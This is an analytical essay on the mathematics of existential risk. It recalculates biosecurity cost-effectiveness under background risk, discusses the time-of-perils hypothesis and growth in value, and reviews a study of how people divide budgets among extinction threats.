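| Death tolls | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 |

Millett and Snyder-Beattie stressed that the models were rough, but concluded that reducing extinction risk was at least 100 times as cost-effective as standard biosecurity work. The lowest cost they found for preventing smaller attacks was $250,000 per life-year.

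### Adding the other dangers

Thorstad keeps the price, the population and the 1% cut, but replaces the fixed 10^16 life-years with an expected number of future life-years that depends on r, the total risk per century. Ten billion people live 10^12 life-years in a century. If b is the biological risk per century, the formulas for removing part of a threat give a gain of 10^12 × 0.01b/(r(r − 0.01b)) life-years when the cut is permanent, and 10^12 × 0.01b/r when it lasts one century.

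Take the survey's 2% risk of an engineered pandemic and a total risk of 20%. The programme lowers the biological risk from 2% to 1.98%, a cut of 0.0002. If the cut lasts for ever, the gain is

10^12 × 0.0002/(0.2 × 0.1998) = 5 billion life-years,

and $250 billion divided by 5 billion is $50 per life-year. If the cut lasts one century, the gain is

10^12 × 0.0002/0.2 = 1 billion life-years,

at $250 each. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure for the same biological risk was 12.5 cents.

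The next table applies Thorstad's formulas to all the risk estimates in the 2017 paper.

| Model | Lasting cut, total risk 20% | Lasting cut, total risk 1% | One-century cut, total risk 20% | One-century cut, total risk 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $50 to $2,000 | $0.25 to $5 | $250 to $10,000 | $25 to $500 |
| Laboratory | $12,500 to $625,000 | $31 to $1,600 | $62,500 to $3.1 million | $3,100 to $156,000 |
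| Death tolls | $7,100 to $20,000 | $18 to $50 | $36,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

The laboratory and death-toll rows match the working paper apart from rounding, but the survey row does not. Thorstad copied the survey's lower risk as 0.005 instead of 0.0005. He kept the original cost of $5.00 beside it, although a risk of 0.005 would give $0.50. The same error makes the upper end of each of his recalculated survey ranges ten times too low. For example, he prints $1,000 where the table above has $10,000.

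His range for a one-century cut at a total risk of 1% also contains a slip. It starts at $13, which is the result if biological risk is 2%. Biological risk can't exceed the total, and he says in a footnote that he capped it at 1% for this case. With that cap, the range starts at $25. Both slips make biosecurity look cheaper than it should, so correcting them strengthens his case.

Thorstad compares these costs with a benchmark of about $100 per life-year, which he bases on the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimates that the best global health programmes save a life for several thousand dollars. At a total risk of 20%, the one-century programme misses the benchmark on every model. At 1%, it meets the benchmark only at the higher end of the survey's risk estimates.

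The one-century formula simplifies to $25 divided by biology's share of the total risk. The result is $100 or less only if biological threats make up at least a quarter of all extinction risk. Ord estimates the risk at one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in six for all existential threats, so the share is a fifth and the cost is $125 per life-year. On those numbers, the programme comes close to the benchmark even if risk never falls.

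The benchmark is also demanding. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that rich countries usually consider anything under $100,000 a reasonable price for a year of healthy life. At a total risk of 20%, the survey and death-toll estimates for a one-century cut are still within that limit. They are also still below the $250,000 per life-year for preventing smaller attacks, although most are no longer 100 times lower. Background risk weakens the claim that this programme outperforms the best charities much more than it weakens the claim that governments should pay for it.

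### How long does the 1% cut last?

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's original estimate values a 1% reduction in biological risk during one century. They describe their $250 billion as the price of "1 century's worth of global protection", and N is the number of catastrophes expected in one century. Their formula multiplies the risk reduction by the full 10^16 life-years, so it treats the following million years as having no risk at all. Thorstad instead reads the estimate as the value of reducing biological risk by 1% in every future century. He argues that people today could not do that, and offers his one-century figures as a correction.

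The arithmetic supports this reading. If the cut in risk lasted and there were no other dangers, protection in each of 10,000 centuries would save all the later centuries, on average half of the total. At the laboratory model's lowest risk, the gain would be about 5,000 times what the formula gives, so N × L × R was probably not meant to value a lasting cut.

Thorstad's objection about persistence is therefore misplaced, but the original estimate is still too low. It should be compared with the one-century columns, and background risk accounts for the whole increase from 12.5 cents to $250. Thorstad attributes only the increase to $50 to background risk and the rest to persistence.

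His division of the blame is especially misleading at a total risk of 1%. The lasting-cut figures for the laboratory and death-toll models then match the original ones, but this doesn't mean a 1% background risk is harmless. The figures match because two large changes cancel out. The constant risk shortens the expected future from 10,000 centuries to 100, and making the cut permanent multiplies its value by about 100.

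In the lasting-cut columns, one century's spending also buys permanent protection. If the $250 billion had to be spent again every century, then at a total risk of 20% per century humanity would pay for an average of five centuries, or $1.25 trillion. The cost per life-year would rise from $50 back to $250.

### Was it a mistake?

In the discussion of Thorstad's paper, Ord objected to the word "mistake" because he thought Thorstad had found no mathematical error and only preferred different assumptions about risk and population. Ord thought it reasonable to assume that humanity has the expected lifespan of a typical species, and more contentious to assume that risk stays high. He added that if humanity had even a 1-in-400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus, a million years would be an underestimate of its expected lifespan. Someone asked him why continued high risk was the more contentious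 assumption, and called this the central disagreement.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie stated their assumption about humanity's lifespan openly. But species lifespans reflect natural hazards, and the survey they used for pandemics gave a median of 19% for extinction from all causes before 2100. Using the survey's 2% for engineered pandemics, the programme would cost about $240 per life-year if a 19% risk recurred every century, but about 15 cents if the other dangers disappeared after this century. The survey doesn't show which is more likely, since it covered only risks before 2100.

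The 2017 paper contains something close to a background-risk calculation. Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeated their estimates with future costs and benefits discounted, for policymakers concerned mainly with the near term. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the survey model's cost rose to between $770 and $30,000 per life-year. Thorstad's pessimistic case, a constant risk of 20% a century, is equivalent to a discount rate of 0.22% a year, so their discounted figures give the future less weight than his case does. However, they didn't connect the discounting with other threats to humanity.

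Thorstad also notes in a footnote that Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate N and L separately, although the two are related, because a world with more dangerous biology probably has a shorter future. Multiplying the separate averages therefore overstates the benefit. Ord found this problem more interesting than the main objections. He also suggested that the estimates might be right as averages but depend heavily on a small chance of an extremely long future. In that case, he thought, critics should ask whether expected value is a good way to compare such gambles.

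Suppose that risk either stays at 20% a century forever or falls so far after this century that humanity can expect another million years. The chance of the safer future needed to bring the one-century programme down to $100 per life-year varies greatly between the models. With the survey's 2% risk of an engineered pandemic, it is 1 in 1,300. At the highest risk in the death-toll model, it is about 18%. At the lowest risk in the laboratory model, even certainty of the safer future would leave the cost near $1,600 per life-year.

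## Does high overall risk weaken the case for reducing it?

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that if humanity faces a high risk in every century, it probably has a short future, so reducing this century's risk saves less than people think. This challenges the assumption that a likely catastrophe is more worth preventing than an unlikely one, which Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) describes as common. Thorstad's argument holds if risk stays high. If risk is high now but will soon fall, today's danger can make reducing it more valuable, so much depends on whether risk will fall, how soon and how far.

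### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts with the model introduced earlier, in which value and risk are the same in every century, and calls it the Simple Model. In 2022, Thorstad credited it to both Ord and Adamczewski, but Adamczewski has since said that it is Ord's work.

An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f removes a slice of risk equal to fr. Surviving the century is worth v/r, so the gain is

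fr × v/r = fv.

If each century has value v and later centuries keep the original risk, the gain from halving this century's risk is the same however high that risk is. Halving it from 20% to 10% raises the expected value of the future from 4v to 4.5v, and halving it from 2% to 1% raises the value from 49v to 49.5v. At the higher risk, the action removes ten times as much risk, but the future it saves is expected to be a tenth as long. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only v.

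Thorstad also considers absolute cuts, because halving a 20% risk may be harder than halving a 2% risk. If a cut lowers the risk from r to r − f, the gain is fv/r. A cut of one percentage point (f = 0.01) is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%, so the same absolute cut is less valuable when risk is higher.

These results depend on using the same r for this century and all later ones. If this century's risk is r₁ and every later century's is r₂, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains f × r₁ × v/r₂. The gain therefore rises with risk this century and falls with risk in later centuries. A 10% cut gains 0.1v if both risks are 20%, 1v if risk is 20% now and 2% later, and 0.01v if it is 2% now and 20% later. Ord's one in six and most of the other well-known estimates cover only about a century, so they don't directly estimate r₂.

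This century's risk is easy to confuse with the risk in later centuries. A commenter on Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper used the formula with separate values for the two, and concluded that cutting this century's risk from 20% to 10% gains 0.5v whether later risk is 20% or 2%. With later risk at 2%, the formula gives a rise from 40v to 45v, a gain of 5v, which is ten times as large.

### If later centuries are worth more

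Future centuries may hold more people, living longer and better lives. For any pattern of growth, reducing this century's risk by a fraction f multiplies the chance of reaching every later century by the same amount, so the gain is

W × fr/(1 − r),

where W is the value of the whole future before the cut. At a risk of 20%, a 10% cut is worth a fortieth of W.

Thorstad lets the value of the Nth century grow in proportion to N or to N². The cut is worth fv/r with linear growth and fv(2 − r)/r² with quadratic growth. An appendix to *High risk, low reward* adds cubic growth, which might describe a civilisation spreading through space in all directions. The table gives the value of a 10% relative cut in this century's risk.

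| Growth in value | Risk 20% a century | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% | Risk 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth makes reducing risk more valuable at every level of risk, but far more so when risk is low. Under quadratic growth, the same relative reduction is about one ten-thousandth as valuable at 20% risk as at 0.2%, because most of the value lies in distant centuries that a high-risk civilisation is unlikely to reach.

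Exponential growth in value can offset even a high constant risk. If value grows by at least 25% each century, or only about 0.2% a year, it offsets a 20% risk per century and the expected value of the future is infinite. Thorstad replies that exponential growth cannot continue indefinitely. At 2.1% a year, world income per person would exceed $10^100 within 110 centuries. He adds that a million times more wealth need not mean a million times more wellbeing.

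However, growth could make a large difference without lasting forever. Suppose each of the next ten centuries is worth v and each one after that is worth a million v, because humanity has settled space or runs vast numbers of digital minds. At a constant risk of 20%, a 10% cut is worth about 10,700v. At a constant 0.2%, it is worth about 98,000v, so multiplying the risk by 100 only divides the gain by about nine. The forum reply *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* similarly argues that a space civilisation certain to destroy itself after 10,000 years might still create enormous value before then.

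If the jump comes after 50 centuries instead of ten, the same cut at 20% risk is worth only about 1.5v. Thorstad says expansion has to begin soon to strengthen the case for reducing risk. In an online discussion, he acknowledged that he had not modelled logistic growth, in which value rises quickly and then levels off. The Simple Model gives low values at every level of risk because it has no growth. With growth, the gain stays low only if risk is high and the growth is slow or late.

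### Cuts that last for ever

An action might also reduce risk in later centuries. If it cuts the risk by a fraction f in every century, the earlier formula for permanent removal becomes

f/(1 − f) × v/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v. A permanent 10% cut in that risk adds 0.56v. A permanent 90% cut lowers the risk to 2% per century and adds 45v, for a total of 49v. Thorstad considers this gain modest, given that no realistic policy could achieve such a cut. Eliminating all risk for a limited period is not much better, because each fully protected century adds only v.

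Under the formula, a given relative cut in risk is worth more when risk is low, but that comparison can mislead. Harris notes that permanently reducing risk to a particular level is worth about the same wherever it started. For example, if an action permanently brings the risk down to 0.1%, the future becomes worth 999v whether the risk was 20% or 2% before. Reaching that level takes a much larger reduction if the starting risk is high.

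### The time of perils

Thorstad thinks the best way to reconcile high risk today with an enormous value for reducing it is the time-of-perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. The idea is often traced to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations across the universe acquiring the power to destroy themselves. Some learn to control it and become safe, and the others die out. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023) examines the case for prioritising existential risk on this basis.

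In Thorstad's version, the risk is r a century for N centuries and much lower afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) f V_safe,

where V_safe is the value of the future once the dangerous period is over. This is the earlier formula for a world that becomes safer, with fr as the slice removed. Any large gain comes almost entirely from the part after the plus sign.

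With r at 20% and later risk at 1 in 10,000 a century, V_safe is 9,999v. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, a 10% cut raises the chance of reaching safety by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 1.6 percentage points, which is worth 160v. The table gives the total gain for other cases.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
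| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |

The text of *High risk, low reward* gives 160v for a later risk of 0.1%, but the paper's formula and table both give 16v.

With 50 dangerous centuries, later safety contributes only 0.004v even at the lowest risk in the table. The remaining 0.1v is the value the Simple Model would give. Thorstad compares this to the situation of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for them to spend heavily on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend. But if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

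A long dangerous period and a high later risk can each make a reduction in risk almost worthless. If the risk is 20% per century, ten extra dangerous centuries divide the chance of reaching safety by about nine, which nearly cancels the benefit of a later risk that is ten times lower.

If the dangerous period is short, higher risk makes a relative cut more valuable. The gain from later safety is proportional to r(1 − r)^(N−1), which is largest when r equals 1/N, or 50% for two dangerous centuries. With two dangerous centuries, a 10% cut is worth about 20v at a risk of 2% and 160v at 20%. With 50, the same increase in risk lowers the gain from 7.5v to 0.1v.

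An absolute cut always loses value as risk rises, but the loss is small when only two centuries are dangerous. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 98v at a risk of 2% and 80v at 20%. Under a short time of perils, high risk only slightly weakens the case for absolute cuts, and it strengthens the case for relative ones.

### Modelling years and persistence

Centuries are a coarse unit for actions whose effects may last only a few years. Muñoz Morán's model for Rethink Priorities works in years and treats how long an action's effects last as a separate variable. If the annual risk is constant and adds up to 20% over a century, cutting that annual risk by 10% for five years adds about half a year to humanity's expected future. Sustaining the cut for a century adds about nine years.

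In a time of perils, most of the benefit comes from acting while the danger lasts. Suppose the risk is 20% in each of the first two centuries and 0.01% per century after that. Cutting the risk by 10% in both dangerous centuries is worth 324v, about twice as much as cutting it in only one. Continuing the cut for another eight centuries would add only about 0.5v, because so little risk would remain. Making the cut permanent would add about 750v, since the safe period would last about 11% longer on average, but few institutions could hope to have an effect that lasts a million years.

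Muñoz Morán combined five patterns of growth in value with four patterns of risk to get 20 scenarios. Risk could stay constant, fall after one dangerous period (a "time of perils"), return for a second dangerous period, or decline exponentially towards a low level. The value of an action with a given persistence varied across the scenarios by a factor of roughly 100 million. Adding a second dangerous period lowered the action's value by only about a quarter under his default settings. Under a time of perils, switching from constant value to cubic growth multiplied the action's value by 11 million.

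All 20 scenarios gave a finite value, even in a universe that lasts for ever. Critics objected that this follows from the minimum set for later risk. In the time-of-perils scenario, the default minimum is 0.01% a year, or about 1% a century, which is a hundred times the lowest later risk in Thorstad's table. At that rate, humanity has about a 10^−43 chance of lasting another million years. A civilisation that had already been safe for two million years would face the same odds for the next million, which is hard to believe.

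The later risk per century largely determines the result, because the expected length of the safe period in centuries is about 1 divided by that risk. With two dangerous centuries at 20%, a 10% cut is worth 1.6v if later risk is 1% a century and 16,000v if it is one in a million. If risk fell towards zero fast enough, the expected future would be infinite unless something else, such as the physical limits of the universe, ended it. Muñoz Morán agreed that people should not rely on the default numbers, and he welcomed models in which risk keeps declining. His results are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for estimating the value of any particular policy.

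### Averaging over possible hazard rates

Nobody knows what the risk will be in a thousand years. The expected value is the average of the future's value at each possible rate, as with the two rates from the Stern Review and Ng, and the low rates contribute most to that average.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that humanity faces a constant risk of 20% a century and a 10% chance that it faces a constant risk of 0.1%. The average risk this century is 18%, and at a constant 18% the future would be worth about 4.6v. But the expected value across the two scenarios is 0.9 × 4v + 0.1 × 999v, or 103.5v, and more than 96% of it comes from the safer scenario.

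Surviving is also evidence that the risk was low. The table shows what someone should believe after humanity has survived for various lengths of time.

| Centuries survived | Chance that humanity is in the safer scenario | Average risk in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 18% |
| 10 | 51% | 9.9% |
| 20 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 99.99% | 0.1% |

The average risk falls steadily even though the risk in each scenario is constant. The economist Martin Weitzman found the same pattern in discounting, where uncertainty about the right discount rate makes the effective rate for the distant future approach the lowest possible one. A person who expects a 20% risk this century therefore need not expect a 20% risk in the fiftieth century if humanity survives that long.

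A longer expected future does not automatically make risk reduction more valuable. In the Simple Model, cutting risk by 10% is worth 0.1v at any constant risk, so its average value across the dangerous and safer scenarios is also 0.1v. Multiplying the average risk removed (1.8 percentage points) by the average value of surviving (104.5v) would give 1.9v, which is 19 times too high. This calculation combines the large risk of the dangerous scenario with the long future of the safer one, but neither scenario has both.

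The result changes if risk is high now in both cases. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for the next two centuries, with a 10% chance that it then falls to 0.01% and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. The same cut is now worth 0.9 × 0.1v + 0.1 × 160v, or about 16v. Uncertainty about later risk therefore strengthens the case for reducing risk only if it includes some chance that high risk now will be followed by low risk later. This is the time-of-perils hypothesis, and it can matter even if it is improbable.

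### Is a small chance of safety enough?

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that if there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state of near-zero risk, preventing a catastrophe is only ten times less valuable than if that were certain. Adding a 90% chance that some other disaster would strike first brings the total reduction to a factor of 100, which the reply considers negligible compared with the size of the possible future. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites a related view from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly sure either that humans will survive a billion years or that they won't.

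The arithmetic is correct, and the chance of safety can matter even if it is much lower than 10%. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, the expected gain from later safety exceeds the Simple Model's 0.1v if the hypothesis has more than about a 1 in 1,600 chance of being true. With ten dangerous centuries, the threshold is about 1 in 270.

Thorstad had already answered a similar argument when he discussed his 2022 paper online. He accepted that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils could, on many assumptions, give risk reduction an astronomical value. But he thought people who prioritise the far future could not keep accepting tenfold or larger cuts to that value. If reducing existential risk initially looks 10^15 times better than the alternatives, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a time of perils reduces that advantage to 10^10. Doubts about the moral theory,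 or about whether the future will be good, would reduce it further.

He also said that the exact form of the hypothesis matters, because risk might fall but occasionally rise again. If one century in every hundred carried a 20% risk and the others 0.01%, the safe future would be worth about 480v instead of 9,999v. Someone who gives a 10% chance that risk will fall may give a much smaller chance that it will fall by a factor of thousands and never rise again.

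Most of all, Thorstad wanted a positive argument that risk will fall. Under the hypothesis, risk has recently risen, will soon drop almost to zero, and will then stay there forever. He thought few quantities in nature behave this way, and that without further evidence the hypothesis might deserve a probability below one in a million, or even one in a billion.

A commenter found this level of confidence unreasonable. He argued that humanity's survival so far suggests risk was low for most of history. Anyone who thinks it is now 20% already accepts that it has changed dramatically once, and a return to low risk may be no stranger than permanently high risk. Similarly, people sometimes face a high chance of death from an infection or an attack, but they rarely face a one-in-five chance repeatedly. Another commenter replied that slow cycles, steady trends and rare sudden jumps would all tend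 to leave risk high for a long time. The first commenter conceded that he had overlooked cycles, but still thought that such considerations alone could justify odds of at most about a thousand to one against a time of perils.

If the odds against later safety are a thousand to one, the chance of it would add 0.16v to the value of the 10% cut, assuming two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%. If the odds are a million to one, it would add almost nothing. Comparisons with infections or cycles are too loose to be a basis for choosing between those odds, so the choice has to rest on specific reasons to expect risk to fall or to stay high.

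Another argument in the forum reply depends much more on tiny chances of vast value. It gives a 0.01% chance to Bostrom's estimate of 10^52 future lives, which leaves 10^48 in expectation. Lowering extinction risk by 1 in 10^20 would save 10^28 expected lives, or 10^26 after dividing by 100 to account for Thorstad's objections. The reply also considers one-in-a-trillion chances of far larger populations and a chance of infinite value.

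Commenters objected that if any chance of infinite value makes an action's expected value infinite, then every action has infinite expected value and actions can't be compared this way. One pointed out that in ordinary life, people who offer larger rewards are usually less likely to deliver them. *High risk, low reward* notes that humanity can reach only a finite region of space, and that giving so much weight to very small probabilities is controversial.

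Someone can reject this argument and still accept the one based on a 10% chance of safety. Suppose ten billion people live for a century each, with no population growth, and an action cuts this century's risk by one-millionth of its level. The expected number of lives saved is 10,000 in the Simple Model, and about 1.6 million if there is a 10% chance that risk falls to 0.01% after two dangerous centuries. The action still has a small chance of success, but the estimate does not depend on 10^52 lives or on infinite value.

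### Reasons to expect risk to fall or stay high

Thorstad gives a general reason to doubt that risk will fall. People who think risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. He also examines three reasons for expecting it to fall.

Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Ord imagines a civilisation that becomes more patient, prudent and united as it matures. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a drop in risk by a factor of thousands. At least two countries already contain more than 15% of the world's people, and many contain at least 5%. He argues that uniting countries of this size would increase the number of people each government cares about at most twentyfold, and so could make reducing risk at most 20 times as important to it. Governments'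 patience is also limited, because voters may reject a government that is much more patient than they are.

The twentyfold limit applies to a government's motives, though, and some dangers come from rivalry. Two hostile states may each build weapons that neither would want if it could trust the other. Uniting them could remove most of that danger even if neither came to care more about future generations. It would do less to reduce the danger from a small group that wanted to release a pathogen.

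Risk might also fall if richer societies choose to spend more on safety, as they do in an earlier version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he doubts that societies will spend as wisely as the model requires.

Space settlement could also protect humanity by spreading it out. If ten settlements each had an independent 20% chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in ten million. But the worst dangers might not be independent. If there were also a 1% chance per century of a catastrophe that reached every settlement, no number of settlements could bring the total risk below 1%. In the table above, when later risk is 1%, a 10% cut in risk today is worth at most 1.6v.

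Settling space would help most with natural disasters, but Ord puts the risk from these at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for all risks combined. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligence able to control the Earth, or that Mars would be safe from people able to infect everyone on Earth. Settlements around distant stars would be better protected, because even light takes years to travel between them, but he expects it to take many millennia to establish them.

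Some commenters were more optimistic about settlements within the solar system, arguing that asteroids and artificial habitats could hold many of them long before anyone reached another star. Airlocks and long journeys would make it harder for an accidentally released pathogen to spread and give people elsewhere more time to respond. Another commenter thought settlement might increase the danger, since weapons could probably cross astronomical distances and trust would be hard to build across them. Settlement seems likely to help much more against accidents than against deliberate attacks.

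Protective technology may lower risk more directly. Cheap sensors could detect new pathogens early, and better barriers and sterilisation could stop them from spreading. Small communities able to make their own food and equipment could recover if global trade collapsed. One commenter thought humanity had a better than even chance of becoming this robust.

In the discussion of Harris's summary, another commenter connected this to technological maturity, Bostrom's term for a state in which humanity has nearly all the technological capabilities it could ever have. Few new inventions would then create unexpected dangers, and people could build defences against the known ones. Risk could stay at 10% a century only if some threat had no defence, or none that people would pay for. The commenter put the chance of such a threat at perhaps 20%. This answers Thorstad's point about ever more powerful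 technology, provided that humanity survives until progress slows and then builds the defences.

The most disputed reason for believing in a time of perils is advanced AI. A superintelligent system that shared human goals might defend against pathogens, weapons and hostile AI, and enforce agreements for a very long time. *High risk, low reward* mentions this in a footnote but does not assess it, because the questions are too large for one paper. A critic in the discussion of Harris's summary called this unsatisfactory, since AI is the main reason many people believe in a time of perils. Others defended the choice and thought it was wishful to expect near-zero risk. Thorstad's paper gives good reasons to doubt several routes to safety, but because it leaves out AI, it cannot show that safety is unlikely overall.

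AI could also keep risk high. As long as AI systems are much more capable than people, there may be some chance every century that people lose control of them. To bring lasting safety, a protective system would have to keep its goals for millions of years and cooperate with similar systems in distant settlements. It would also have to be extremely effective. Permanently lowering the risk from 20% to 10% a century would raise the value of the future only from 4v to 9v, whereas lowering it to 0.01% would raise it to 9,999v.

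## How does reducing one threat change the value of reducing another?

The formulas so far assume that an intervention doesn't change background risk. Other people may reduce that risk, though, which would make the intervention more valuable. In the earlier asteroid example, deflecting the asteroid adds 8 percentage points to humanity's chance of surviving the century, and removing the other dangers instead adds 18. Doing both adds 28, two more than the separate gains combined, because it also saves humanity in the futures where both disasters would have struck.

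Economists call two things complements if having one makes the other more valuable. Protections against independent threats are complements because the chance of surviving all the threats is a product, so raising one factor increases the effect of raising another. This increase is usually small for risk reductions that last one century, but it can be large for longer-lasting ones. Permanently removing five percentage points from a total risk of 20% a century gains 1.67v, as in the earlier example. If someone else has already permanently removed five points from another threat, the same reduction gains 3.33v, because the future it protects is longer.

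### Ranking two threats against each other

Suppose a funder can cut this century's risk from threat A by x or its risk from threat B by y. Let s_A and s_B be the chances of surviving each threat, s₀ the chance of surviving everything else, and C the continuation value at the end of the century. The gains are

x × s_B × s₀ × C for threat A, and y × s_A × s₀ × C for threat B.

Both gains contain s₀ and C, so these cancel when the funder compares the two options. If a war has a 50% chance of killing everyone, both options lose half their value and the better one remains better. But background risk matters when the funder compares either option with something else, such as buying malaria nets. A constant total risk of 20% a century made each life-year from the biosecurity programme 2,000 times as expensive. It would raise the cost per life-year by the same factor for any other one-century programme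 against extinction whose original estimate assumed the same million-year future.

The cancellation requires both cuts to happen at the same time and last equally long. The table compares four cuts at two levels of constant total risk.

| Cut in risk | Gain at 20% a century | Gain at 2% a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point, this century | 0.05v | 0.5v |
| 0.1 point, every century | 0.025v | 2.6v |
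| 0.2 point, this century | 0.01v | 0.1v |
| 1 point, ten centuries from now | 0.005v | 0.41v |

If total risk is 20% per century, a one-point cut for this century alone is worth twice as much as a permanent cut of 0.1 points, but if total risk is 2%, the permanent cut is worth five times as much as the one-century cut. Total risk also affects whether a small cut now is better than a larger one later. Cutting risk by 0.2 points now is better than cutting it by one point in ten centuries' time if total risk is 20%, but worse if it is 2%.

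Permanently removing a larger threat is always worth more than permanently removing a smaller one, but how much more depends on the background risk. If other dangers total 14% a century, removing a 5% threat is worth about six times as much as removing a 1% threat. If they total 0.1%, it is worth 23 times as much. A funder can ignore the background when both threats cost the same to remove. If the 5% threat costs ten times as much, removing it is better value for money when other dangers total 0.1%, but removing the 1% threat is better value when they total 14%.

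### How to divide a budget

A cut of one percentage point in one risk can be more valuable than the same cut in another. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) consider two catastrophes, one that humanity has a 4% chance of surviving and one that it has a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the first chance to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, although it adds only five points rather than 40. The first change brings the chance of surviving both to 9% × 40%, or 3.6%, and the second brings it to 4% × 80%, or 3.2%.

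This is less surprising in terms of cumulative hazard. The first change multiplies a survival probability by 2.25, which lowers the total cumulative hazard by 0.81. The second multiplies a survival probability by 2, which lowers the total by 0.69. Overall survival depends only on the total, so the option that removes more cumulative hazard is always better, whichever threat it reduces.

Elga and colleagues then work out how to divide a fixed budget among several independent threats. Let s be the chance of surviving a threat with no spending and a the number of percentage points that the whole budget would add to that chance. Each dollar spent on a threat adds the same number of points. If a share v of the budget goes to the threat, the chance of surviving it becomes s + av, and a little more spending raises the logarithm of overall survival at the rate

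a/(s + av) = 1/(s/a + v).

The next dollar should therefore go to the threat with the lowest s/a + v. Money goes first to the threat with the lowest s/a, until its s/a + v rises to the next lowest. Money is then split between those two threats until their s/a + v reaches the third lowest, and so on. Elga and colleagues call s/a the "complacency" of a threat, because a high ratio means that there is little to fear from the threat or that money can do little about it.

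The next table applies the rule to three invented threats.

| Chance of survival before | Points added by the whole budget | Ratio s/a | Best share of budget | Chance of survival after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 0.5 | 87.5% | 55% |
| 50% | 40 | 1.25 | 12.5% | 55% |
| 60% | 30 | 2 | 0% | 60% |

This raises the chance of surviving all three threats from 6% to 18.2%, compared with 14.8% for an even split. A given sum reduces the risk from either of the first two threats by the same number of percentage points, but the one humanity is less likely to survive gets seven times as much money.

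### How people divide it

To find out whether people follow this rule, Elga and colleagues asked Americans recruited online to imagine running an organisation that works on existential risk. Each participant divided a hypothetical $100 million among three independent disasters, aiming to minimise the chance that any of them happened. The instructions gave the probability of each disaster and the reduction that the whole budget would buy. Each participant did six of the 120 different tasks. The first experiment used the answers of the 783 people, out of 1,199 recruited, who finished and passed an attention check.

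The participants spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is 0 if all the money goes to one threat and about 1.10 if three threats get equal shares. The participants' allocations had an average entropy of 1.03, compared with 0.83 for the best allocations.

Participants also gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. The researchers fitted a simple formula that weights the chance of survival and the effect of spending separately. Weights of 0.97 for survival and 2.39 for the effect of spending best matched the participants' choices, while weights of 3.63 and 2.98 best matched the optimal allocations. Participants' weight on the effect of spending was therefore fairly close to optimal, but their weight on survival was only about a quarter of what it should have been.

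A second experiment tested whether better explanations would help. One group of 797 people saw the same tasks described as avoiding disasters. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which full funding would multiply each chance of survival, which is almost the answer. Neither change improved the allocations. The multiplying factors seem to have confused people, since 59% of that group failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the others. Across all three groups, 2,072 people passed.

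Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with the total risk it would leave, instead of asking them to compare projects one at a time. The suggestion seems sensible, but they did not test it. Their participants were members of the public working with abstract numbers, and policymakers with time and advisers might do better.

### How much does the mistake matter?

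When Elga presented the study online, a commenter pointed out that its example task gave humanity only a 0.08% chance of surviving all three disasters. He thought the real chance of surviving the near future was close to 100%, and that simply adding up the cuts in risk would then be accurate enough. If two threats have risks r₁ and r₂, and someone cuts them by d₁ and d₂, the chance of surviving both rises by

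(1 − r₂)d₁ + (1 − r₁)d₂ + d₁d₂.

If both risks are at most 10%, the two brackets lie between 0.9 and 1, and the last term is negligible for small cuts. For example, cutting two 10% risks by one point each raises the chance of surviving both by 1.81 points, while simple addition gives 2. Elga accepted this, but the effect grows with the risks. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving one threat and a 99% chance of surviving another, an extra point on the first is worth about 24% more than an extra point on the second.

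On Ord's estimates of one in ten for AI and one in 30 for engineered pandemics, a one-percentage-point cut in the risk from AI is worth only about 7% more than the same cut in the risk from pandemics. The cost of achieving each cut will usually matter far more than this difference. But for someone who puts the risk from AI at 90%, the cut in AI risk is worth nearly ten times as much as the cut in pandemic risk. People who expect AI to kill everyone therefore have a reason to concentrate on AI risk beyond how much they can reduce it.

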